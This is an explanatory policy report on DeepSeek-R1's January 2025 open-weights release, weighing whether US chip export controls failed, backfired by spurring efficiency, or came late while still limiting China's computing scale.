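# DeepSeek-R1's open release and the reach of export controls on AI

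## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which controls were in force

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers a question. This helps most in mathematics, programming and science. DeepSeek said R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, modify it and build products on it.

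The release drew attention far outside the field because it came from China. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train such models, and it had secured similar restrictions from Japan and the Netherlands on the machines that make those chips. These are supplier controls, meaning export restrictions set by the states whose companies supply the inputs to AI. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which Fortune (2025) reported as the largest one-day loss of any US company. Commentators and policymakers began asking whether the controls had failed.

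### The company and what it published

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It started in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and ran its own data centres. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund in 2015, also founded DeepSeek and heads it. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of the company's skill to its origins in High-Flyer, because fast trading rewards engineers who can make hardware run faster and the fund had bought a large stock of Nvidia's A100 chips before any US rule prevented it. Specialists had followed DeepSeek's models and papers for at least a year, but hardly anyone else in the West had heard of the company.

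The main part of the release was the model's weights. A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces good answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, where customers use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (an API) and receive only its replies. The provider can filter those exchanges or close an account. Open weights remove that control because anyone in the world can download, run and modify the model for free, as the policy researcher Dean Ball explains in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025).

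DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as downloadable weights and as a service through a website and an API, with the API priced at $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The download included eight models. R1 and a more experimental version, R1-Zero, each have 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at each step. The other six are much smaller, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training existing models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1 so that they gained part of its ability. According to Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1*, a copy of DeepSeek's own description of the models, four of the six started from Qwen2.5 models by the Chinese company Alibaba and two from Llama models by the American company Meta. The smaller models matter for the reach of export controls because some of them run on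 a good laptop.

DeepSeek released a technical paper with the files that described much of the method, but it kept the training data private. "Open weights" is therefore a more exact term for the release than "fully open-source", the phrase DeepSeek used in its announcement. The European Open Source AI Index, which examines what developers disclose about their models, found no datasheet recording what went into training. An outsider could run R1 and retrain it for a new purpose, but could not reproduce it from the published material alone.

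DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a standard free-software licence that allows anyone to use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the material at no charge. The full text, in Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, requires only that copies include the copyright notice and the licence itself, and it disclaims any warranty. It has no clause restricting users by nationality or purpose, and none allowing the owner to withdraw the material. DeepSeek's earlier custom licence for V3, the model underneath R1, restricted use and required those who built on the model to pass the restrictions on. ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces the text, which counted even a model distilled from V3's outputs as a derivative. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that DeepSeek moved V3 to the MIT License only in March 2025, with an updated version.

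The distilled models are built on Llama and Qwen, which other companies license, and DeepSeek's notice lists those licences alongside its own. DeepSeek also stated that customers could use API outputs for distillation, which is a separate permission from using the weights.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 began as V3-Base, a general model trained to predict text, to which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers, with no human-written solutions to copy. A program checked each final result against a known solution or by running the code on test cases, and gave one reward for correctness and another for keeping the working in the prescribed format. The training algorithm scored each answer by subtracting the group's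 average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. This stage alone produced R1-Zero. Over thousands of steps, its working grew longer and it increasingly rechecked its reasoning and tried alternatives, but the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable working, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. A further round of training on selected answers covered ordinary writing as well as reasoning, and a last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

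Ball stresses that, at such an early stage of reasoning models, this sort of reinforcement learning required finding the right algorithm rather than massive computing power. It also required a strong base model, and building one takes a great many chips for weeks or months, so American export controls could hinder that step.

### The chip controls up to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. They usually require exporters to obtain a licence for listed items rather than banning exports outright. For China, the Bureau reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial". The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, so companies cannot easily avoid them by producing outside the United States.

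Four sets of export control rules existed when R1 was released. Unless another source is named, the dates and chips listed below come from *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

- **October 2022.** Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and American help for advanced chip plants in China. The limits barred Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800, versions with a slower interconnect that it made for the Chinese market.

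- **October 2023.** The Bureau barred the A800 and H800 too. It dropped interconnect speed as a test and looked instead at a chip's total performance and its performance density, roughly performance for a given area of chip. The rule also covered sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Nvidia answered with the H20, a cut-down H100 better suited to running models than to training them, and with two lesser chips, the L20 and L2.

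- **December 2024.** New rules barred advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, along with more of the equipment for making it. They added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, the Bureau's register of foreign parties that need special licences. Nvidia could still sell the H20.

- **January 2025.** The AI Diffusion Framework, issued five days before R1, set out worldwide licensing for advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining computing power through third countries. It exempted the United States and 18 partners, put most other countries under a licensing scheme with caps, and kept the presumption of denial for China. The H20 remained on sale.

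NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the government first required a licence for the H20 on 9 April 2025, and that the company had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips that quarter before the requirement. In February, Fortune reported that DeepSeek's success had apparently led Chinese firms to buy more H20s.

The gap between the 2022 and 2023 rules matters for R1 because DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China for about a year. According to CSIS, American officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new chip to fit the limits should have taken years. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that can switch off faulty parts. It made the A800 by blowing some of these fuses on finished A100s, which lowered the interconnect speed but left the processing power intact. The H800 needed only minor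 redesign. The Bureau, as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

The statement that DeepSeek trained R1 "under export controls" is true but a little misleading. Controls were in force throughout the company's existence, but for its first months it could still legally buy hardware close to the best available. The December 2024 and January 2025 rules came too late to affect the training of V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, and can hardly have affected R1.

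The United States imposed the 2022 chip restrictions unilaterally, though the Bureau wrote that it would replace them with multilateral ones if an international control regime adopted the same limits. Allied governments mattered more for equipment, since Dutch and Japanese companies make tools that Chinese chip plants would otherwise buy. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the December 2024 package rewarded this cooperation by exempting a company's exports from its home country if that country applied equivalent controls. The list of 33 exempt countries left out South Korea and Taiwan, both important to the chip industry.

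### Five channels, one of them under control

An AI capability can reach new users through several routes, called diffusion channels. Users can buy chips and train or run a model, use a model through its provider, download published weights, follow a published method, or train another model on an existing model's outputs. The table compares R1's release with the supplier controls in force in January 2025.

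| Diffusion channel | Its place in the R1 case | Did supplier controls touch it in January 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | DeepSeek needed them to train R1, and anyone who runs it needs them too. | Yes: this was the main object of all the rules, though the H20 was still on sale to China. |
| Hosted access | DeepSeek opened an app, a website and an API. | No: the new framework dealt with computing power rented through the cloud, which is a different thing from using a finished model online. |
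| Published weights | DeepSeek posted R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models. | No: the only rule on weights concerned closed models. |
| Published methods | The technical paper explained the reinforcement learning. | No: the Congressional Research Service lists research and open-source technology among the areas still open to China. |
| A model's outputs | DeepSeek allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers. | No: none of the four sets of rules made model outputs a controlled item. |

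DeepSeek thus used four channels in a single day, and the controls covered a fifth, chips. The channels are not fully independent, because a downloaded model is of little use without hardware to run it, and a service with millions of users needs a great deal of hardware. Limiting a country's chips therefore also limits how much it can use weights it already has, but does not restrict methods in the same way. In Ball's words, discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized", and the R1 paper gave other laboratories a detailed account of a technique that OpenAI had kept largely to itself.

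### Why R1 works as a test

By January 2025, DeepSeek, a developer outside the US-led coalition, had trained a near-frontier model, one whose measured performance was close to that of the strongest models then publicly available. That month it released the model with no limit on who could have it. Public debate often conflated the training with the release. If both are called failures of export control, they have separate causes, and either can occur without the other.

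If DeepSeek had trained R1 and kept the weights on its own servers, the controls would still have failed to prevent a strong Chinese model, but DeepSeek could have decided who used it and on what terms. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, followed a closed strategy before it turned to releasing weights. Open weights also reached China from abroad, and many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, whose weights Meta had published from inside the coalition. Even a perfect embargo on chips would not have kept those models out of China, because no Chinese company had to train them. R1's own release included two distilled models that DeepSeek made from Llama.

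The two questions also call for different evidence. Whether controls on inputs can stop a model from being trained depends on which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them, how much it borrowed from American models, and whether Chinese developers could keep pace as the rules tightened. Whether controls can stop a trained model from spreading depends on existing copies, their licences and the hardware needed to run them. A finding that DeepSeek had smuggled all its chips would change the answer to the first question but would not make the released weights any less available.

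The stated aim of the 2022 rule was to "limit" China's ability to obtain advanced chips or develop AI further for uses contrary to American interests. Its chief examples were weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. One strong model from a Chinese company is evidence about that limit, but it does not settle whether the limit slowed China down, since no one can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted supplies of chips. The rules in force in January 2025 did not restrict the spread of a model made in China and given away.

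## The view that the release showed export controls failing

Within days of R1's release, many analysts concluded that American export controls had failed. Most of them claimed both that the controls had not prevented a Chinese company from training a near-frontier model and that the resulting chip shortage had made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek settled the first claim by publishing the model. The second needs much more evidence because it is about cause and effect.

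### A strong model despite the rules

Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the think tank CSIS, wrote in its *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 arrived "contrary to what export controls promised". At about the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match or beat o1 on important tests, so DeepSeek did not look like an exception. Atalan concluded that controls "cannot kill innovation", although he expected them to limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their services.

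*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) extends the argument to the long term, accepting that export controls make computing harder and more expensive to obtain for a while but arguing that they have rarely stopped a technology from eventually spreading. Chinese companies are developing their own AI chips and memory, and they can rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. On this view, the United States does better to keep innovating than to rely on a gap that the controls create.

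Whether R1 shows that the controls failed depends on their purpose. They failed if they were meant to keep China from building strong models at all. If the aim was to preserve a lead, R1 shows that the lead was small in January 2025, but not how small it would have been without the controls. Allen, a CSIS analyst who testified to the House science committee, saw "some merit" in the argument that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the further conclusion that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

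### The fall in technology shares

Investors seemed to draw that further conclusion. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell just under 17%, a loss of $593 billion in market value, and the Nasdaq fell 3.1%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The next morning in Fortune, Nusca (2025) reported double-digit falls at other chipmakers. Ben Thompson suggested in his newsletter Stratechery that one could call the crash in Nvidia's share price the main outcome of the chip ban.

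In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues instead that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI requires. If DeepSeek could train and run such a model for a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, then analysts' forecasts of chip sales were too high. The movement in share prices fits this explanation, since Nvidia fell while Amazon and Meta, which buy chips in large quantities, rose slightly.

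Taboga compares this with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Kimi K3 was also near-frontier, but Moonshot charged roughly what leading American developers did and made no comparable claim of cheap training.

| Change in price | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
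| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but in 2026 rival Chinese laboratories lost the most. Taboga does not treat these figures as measures of the releases' effects. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip shares generally and reacting to renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Even so, the comparison suggests that the January fall had more to do with how cheap R1 was than with a Chinese company reaching the frontier, so the fall is poor evidence of whether export controls were working.

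The forecast behind the fall was also wrong. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled within a year, from $44 billion in the three months ending April 2025 to $82 billion. Thompson and Atalan had both expected something like this, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

### The argument that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

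John Villasenor set out the backfire argument in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the sell-off. He writes that American companies and policymakers commonly assume the most advanced models require massive computing power. Companies that believe this keep buying chips, and their engineers feel less pressure to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers could not keep adding the best chips, so they looked for ways to train models with less computing power. He cites DeepSeek's report on V3 as the result and expects other Chinese companies to be doing similar work. He concludes that the controls, "instead of impeding China's AI progress, may actually be accelerating it".

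He adds this to two older objections, that smugglers run a busy black market in controlled chips and that companies can use chips in other countries without owning them. He also argues that China will eventually make its own leading-edge chips, and will then have both plentiful computing and the efficient methods it developed during the shortage. He concludes that the United States should try to stay ahead of China through investment and light regulation.

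Villasenor also argues that broad controls cost American companies sales abroad while doing little for American leadership. He gives no figures, but the cost became visible a few months later, when the government began requiring licences for the H20 and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

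Others made the causal claim more cautiously. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, writing for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said that limits on computing "likely catalysed some of these innovations". They pointed to memory management and synthetic data (training material that models generate). *DeepSeek's Disruption*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the pressure to innovate as a risk that the American strategy carried from the start.

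The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* describes how the controls could backfire even if China does not catch up at the frontier. It argues that without them, Chinese companies might have copied the enormous capital spending of their American rivals. Instead they learned to build models that run cheaply on modest hardware, which suits mass adoption. Within two months, Chinese companies and public bodies had put DeepSeek's models into internet services, electric cars, schools and government offices. If the country that spreads AI through its economy fastest gains the most from it, slowing China at the frontier could benefit China by pushing it towards adoption.

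As part of this argument, The Diplomat said the United States was unlikely to restrict less advanced chips, but the US government soon required a licence to export the H20. American businesses can also use cheap open models, so China is not the only country to benefit.

### Four techniques and their dates

The backfire argument rests largely on the engineering of V3, the model R1 was built on. Thompson made the strongest technical case for it, writing that all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". People who make the argument most often cite four techniques.

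DeepSeek used sparse expert layers, which divide much of the network into small sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, puts training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The idea predates the export controls, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) builds on expert designs from 2017 and 2021. Thompson notes that people believed OpenAI's GPT-4 had the same structure. DeepSeek's own version, with finer-grained experts and some that every token uses, dates from January 2024.

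**Low-precision arithmetic.** DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can spoil the training. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups to contain the errors, and in trials the training loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. Researchers in Britain had published work on 8-bit training in June 2022, before the first chip rule. DeepSeek's contribution was to make it work on a very large model.

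While writing an answer, a language model keeps a record of every earlier token so that it need not process the text again. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses this record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek introduced the method in May 2024, well after the controls began. But developers in the United States, who faced no such restrictions, had published another way to shrink this record a year earlier.

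DeepSeek's engineers tuned the communication between chips. The H800 exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 for the H100. The engineers avoided a common way of splitting each layer across chips because it needs too much of this traffic. They scheduled calculations to run while data moved, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the transfers, using low-level instructions that most developers never use. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. This work came after the controls, although some of the programming techniques are older.

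The communication work is the best evidence for Thompson's view because it addresses the feature that Nvidia cut to satisfy the rules, but he still overstates the case. Limiting each token to four servers saves traffic on the network between servers, which the chip rules had not slowed. Links within a server are about four times as fast as that network on an H800 and would be about nine times as fast on an H100, so the same routing would have been at least as useful on an H100.

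The other three techniques have a weaker connection to the H800. Thompson describes the chip's limitation as memory bandwidth, but the bandwidth that was cut was between chips. Compressing a model's memory does not speed up those links, and sparse experts make the problem worse. According to the technical report, sending tokens to experts on different servers meant that V3's chips did about as much communication as computation. A developer worried only about slow links would be unlikely to choose that design.

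But DeepSeek also had a limited number of chips, and sparse experts and 8-bit arithmetic help a developer do more with fewer chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the actual number to just over two thousand. The company is saying directly that the controls limited the size of its cluster, but this does not show how scarce chips were across the whole company. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the H800 and H20.

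Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations used to train V3, five of them developed by DeepSeek. By his dates, nine of the 17 appeared before October 2022, and three more came later from developers outside China. This agrees with the French institute Ifri's (2025) description of R1 as an optimisation of existing technology.

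### Testing the backfire claim

Testing whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient would require comparing the company with a version of itself that could buy as many H100s as it could afford. Indirect evidence that scarcity mattered could include internal records showing that engineers chose a technique because they could not get better chips. Other evidence would be Chinese developers improving their efficiency faster than unrestricted developers after October 2022 but not before, or a company that stopped economising once it had plenty of chips.

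Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence of the first kind, at least for communication between chips. Jin and colleagues looked for a wider shift. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for work on compression, cheaper training, memory use and similar topics, then compared Chinese and American output with its level just before the October 2022 rule. China's output rose relative to America's. They call this an association and do not claim that the controls caused it. Some of the rise may reflect the rapid growth of Chinese AI publishing as a whole, because they compared numbers of contributions, not the share of each country's work that was about efficiency.

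The main reply is that efficiency improves even when chips aren't scarce. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, according to which the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before V3 came out. Developers with plenty of chips still have reason to use them efficiently, since they can use any computing they save to train a larger model or serve more customers.

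DeepSeek's own history supports the same conclusion. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s and dates its construction to 2021, before any rule restricted those chips. The builders chose a cheaper version of the A100 server, with slower connections, and wrote software to make up for it. They got about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system in tests of basic calculations, and the cluster as a whole cost about half as much. So the people behind DeepSeek were already using software to compensate for slower connections in order to save money, when no export rule forced them to.

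Developing these methods also took a lot of computing. ChinaTalk argues that extensive access to chips was probably crucial, because engineers develop such techniques by trial and error. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, before using it on V3. Barnett estimates that three of DeepSeek's five innovations each took more than 10²³ operations to develop, around 3,000 times as many as the experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all language models are based on. A tighter chip shortage might have produced fewer efficiency gains.

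Barnett catalogued 36 innovations across V3 and Llama 3, and about half would have been possible with only eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better methods in rival states. This supports the view that controls have a limited reach, but not the view that they speed up invention. Barnett considers it plausible that severe limits would steer researchers towards methods that need less computing power, but he did not test this.

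For the controls to have accelerated Chinese AI, as Villasenor concludes, the gain in efficiency they caused must have outweighed the loss of chips. As a rough model, a developer's effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If controls cut the hardware to a quarter, scarcity must make the methods more than four times as efficient as they would have been anyway. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's leaders put their disadvantage in computing at about fourfold, though the controls need not account for all of it. At the usual threefold improvement a year, a fourfold gain takes about 15 months, and DeepSeek would have needed that gain on top of the progress it would have made with more chips. None of the evidence above shows a gain of that size. Thompson, who believed that the controls had led directly to DeepSeek's innovations, also thought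 the company would do better with more computing.

The controls have had a clearer effect on which chips Chinese companies use. According to *Where Are They Now*, a 2026 Eye on China newsletter, DeepSeek worked with Huawei before launching its V4 model so that it would run on Huawei's chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to it on the day of release. DeepSeek may still have trained V4 on Nvidia's H800s alongside Huawei's hardware. Villasenor's forecast that China would combine efficient methods with its own chips has therefore come partly true for running models, and less clearly for training them. The controls more plausibly explain the move to Chinese chips than the use of sparse experts or 8-bit arithmetic, since a company free to buy Nvidia's best chips would have had little reason to switch.

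## The view that the controls came late and still limit scale

Defenders of the controls replied within days of the sell-off. They accepted that DeepSeek had built a strong model, but pointed out that it had used chips it could buy before the United States closed the main gap in its rules. They also argued that one good model doesn't show the controls failed, because a country short of chips can still train one but can't train as many or serve as many users.

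Lennart Heim, who studies computing power at the research organisation RAND, and Sihao Huang made this case in the newsletter ChinaTalk the week after R1's release. Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin developed it in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and Gregory Allen of CSIS also developed it, in March. The best-known version is Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025.

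Amodei heads Anthropic, an American developer whose models compete with DeepSeek's, so his company gains if Chinese rivals cannot buy chips. He had called for stricter controls a few weeks before R1 came out, so he did not form the position in response to it, but he was also unlikely to change his mind because of it. Outsiders cannot check some of his figures, such as what Anthropic spent on training its own models. The other four writers reach similar conclusions without relying on them.

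### A year of legal H800s

Heim and Huang date the "real" restrictions on AI chips to October 2023, when the rules first covered the H800, which they say nearly matched the H100 in DeepSeek's work. Lin and Heim write that the Commerce Department had already recognised its mistake a month after the October 2022 rules, and former officials told CSIS that it was clear inside the government by December. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China during the year it took to change the rules, though this includes chips that few people use for AI. CSIS also cites press reports that there was little large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China that year because the legal ones were good enough.

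A quicker correction would have made V3 harder to train. According to Lin and Heim, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which computes 6.7 times slower than the H100. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU hours for V3, roughly two months on its 2,000 or so chips. If computing speed had been the only limit, the same run on the same number of H20s would have taken more than a year. To finish in two months, DeepSeek would have needed about 14,000 of them. That would have been a serious obstacle, but a company with enough money might have overcome it.

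Amodei goes further and argues that DeepSeek's hardware shows the controls are working. SemiAnalysis had reported that the company had a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, and he reasons that without controls it would have owned only H100s. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek had little reason to prefer the H100 while it could legally buy something almost as good, and the reported mixture is disputed.

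### When old data centres need new chips

An export rule stops new purchases but doesn't affect chips already in use. Heim and Huang write that, in January 2025, Chinese companies were still using data centres that predated the restrictions and had tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to upgrade or expand. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* makes the same point about timing.

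Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) explains why the effect should grow. The October 2023 rule set its limit at roughly the level of the H100, and that limit does not rise as the best chips improve. A new generation takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and most customers would have to wait until late 2025. So when DeepSeek trained R1, American and Chinese developers were mostly using chips of similar quality. Lin and Heim say that leading chipmakers triple performance with each generation. At that rate, a buyer held to a fixed limit would have chips with a third of the best chips' performance after one generation and a ninth after two.

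Chinese companies could make up for slower chips by using more of them. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. A cluster that size uses more electricity and is harder to coordinate.

The same commentary contains the best evidence against relying on the time lag. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, also made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the rules. Heim estimates that they gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s. He adds that Chinese companies stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory after news of the restrictions leaked in July 2024, five months before they took effect. If Washington keeps closing gaps late and Chinese buyers keep stocking up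 in the meantime, the old supplies may never run out in the way the argument requires.

### Why one good model proves little

V3's training run used only a tiny share of the chips in China. Heim compares computing power to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make its best product, but it makes fewer products in total and each costs more. By this reasoning, controls should leave China with fewer strong developers, who can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, but its best model should still be nearly as good as its American rivals.

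Heim estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing capacity. A chart in the same commentary shows shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio closer to six to one. By either figure, the gap in computing capacity is far wider than the gap between the two countries' best models in early 2025.

Companies also need chips for much more than training. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models for users, though they give no source. Reasoning models need more computing power to run because they write so much before they answer. Running a model also helps to build the next one. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write many answers to each question, and developers use existing models to generate training data. Lin and Heim add that failed experiments use computing power too, and compare the process to a chemist trying many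 mixtures before finding the right one.

The rules in force when R1 came out did little to limit this kind of use, because the H20 was still on sale. Heim said on the podcast of Just Security, a national security publication, that Nvidia was reportedly selling up to a million H20s a year to China. The government was therefore restricting the chips best suited to a single large training run, which it had little hope of preventing, while allowing the chips best suited to serving users. Amodei, Lin and Heim, who all defended the controls, called for limits on the H20, which the government imposed that April.

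A limit on scale also affects some uses more than others. Heim and Huang note that mass surveillance requires a government to run models on an enormous amount of material, so a shortage of chips could be a serious barrier. An application with a single user needs few chips. The 2022 rule named both surveillance and weapons design among its concerns. This argument supports the controls better for surveillance, because a small team of weapons designers might need only one good model.

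### How better methods help both sides

Many people took DeepSeek's efficiency to mean that chips now mattered less. Pilz, Heim and Brown had answered this before the company's rise, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that the cost of a given level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the performance a given budget buys rises, so the developers who spend most also advance. The terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a developer needs.

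In their notation, a developer's performance is *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money it spends on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into calculations, and *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ and better methods improve *f*ₐ. The access effect is the fall in the spending needed to reach a given performance, and the performance effect is the rise in performance at a given level of spending.

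An example with invented numbers shows both. Suppose three developers have 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 identical chips, and a model gains 10 points on a test whenever its developer's effective computing power (chips multiplied by efficiency) grows tenfold. All three developers then learn a method that makes them ten times as efficient, and later a second method that raises their efficiency tenfold again.

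| Developer | Score with the original methods | Score after one tenfold improvement | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 10,000 chips | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 1,000 chips | 30 | 40 | 50 |

At first, only the largest developer can score 50. Through the access effect, one improvement lets a developer with 10,000 chips reach that score, and a second lets a developer with 1,000 chips reach it. Through the performance effect, the same two improvements take the largest developer from 50 to 70 without buying more chips, and it stays 10 points ahead of the next developer throughout. A newspaper that reported only the second developer reaching 50 would give the impression that its shortage of chips no longer mattered.

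The example also shows how large a time lead an advantage in chips might give. If methods improve at the usual estimate of threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 25 months, so a developer with a tenth of the chips trails by about two years. In practice, developers also keep adding hardware. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that computing resources grow 4.6-fold a year, which combines with better methods for a total gain of 13.8-fold a year. If both developers grow at that rate, the smaller one trails by only 10 or 11 months. At a steady rate of progress, the lag lengthens only if the ratio between their chip supplies grows.

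Real developers differ from this example, as Pilz and colleagues discuss. The leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap, and they keep their best methods secret. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can apply them to far more chips, and CSIS suggests that they may benefit more than Chinese companies do.

Other departures from the example help the smaller developers. Some tasks have a maximum score, so progress on them eventually slows. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain. If the test in the example stopped at 60, the second developer would tie for the top score after two improvements. Equal scores can therefore mean that the smaller developer has caught up, or only that the test has become too easy. The example also assumes that developers can use only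 the models they train themselves. Once someone publishes the weights of a model that scores 50, the developer with 1,000 chips can use it immediately.

### Liang Wenfeng on chips

Almost everyone who defends the controls quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2024, months before V3 and R1, a Chinese interviewer asked him about raising money. He replied that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

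In the same interview he said that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results. He multiplied two rough estimates to get this figure. China's best model designs and training techniques might need twice the computing power for a given result. Its developers might also learn half as much from their data, so they would need twice the data, which would double the computing power again.

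Liang was comparing the quality of Chinese and foreign methods, and he did not say that export controls had caused the difference. Heim and Huang quote the figure as a "compute disadvantage", and CSIS reads it as the penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100, which Liang did not mention. The figure can't be used to work out how many chips DeepSeek lost because of the controls. It does show why a shortage hurt, since a company with less efficient methods needs more chips to keep up. DeepSeek was also trying to close this gap, and it released V3 five months later.

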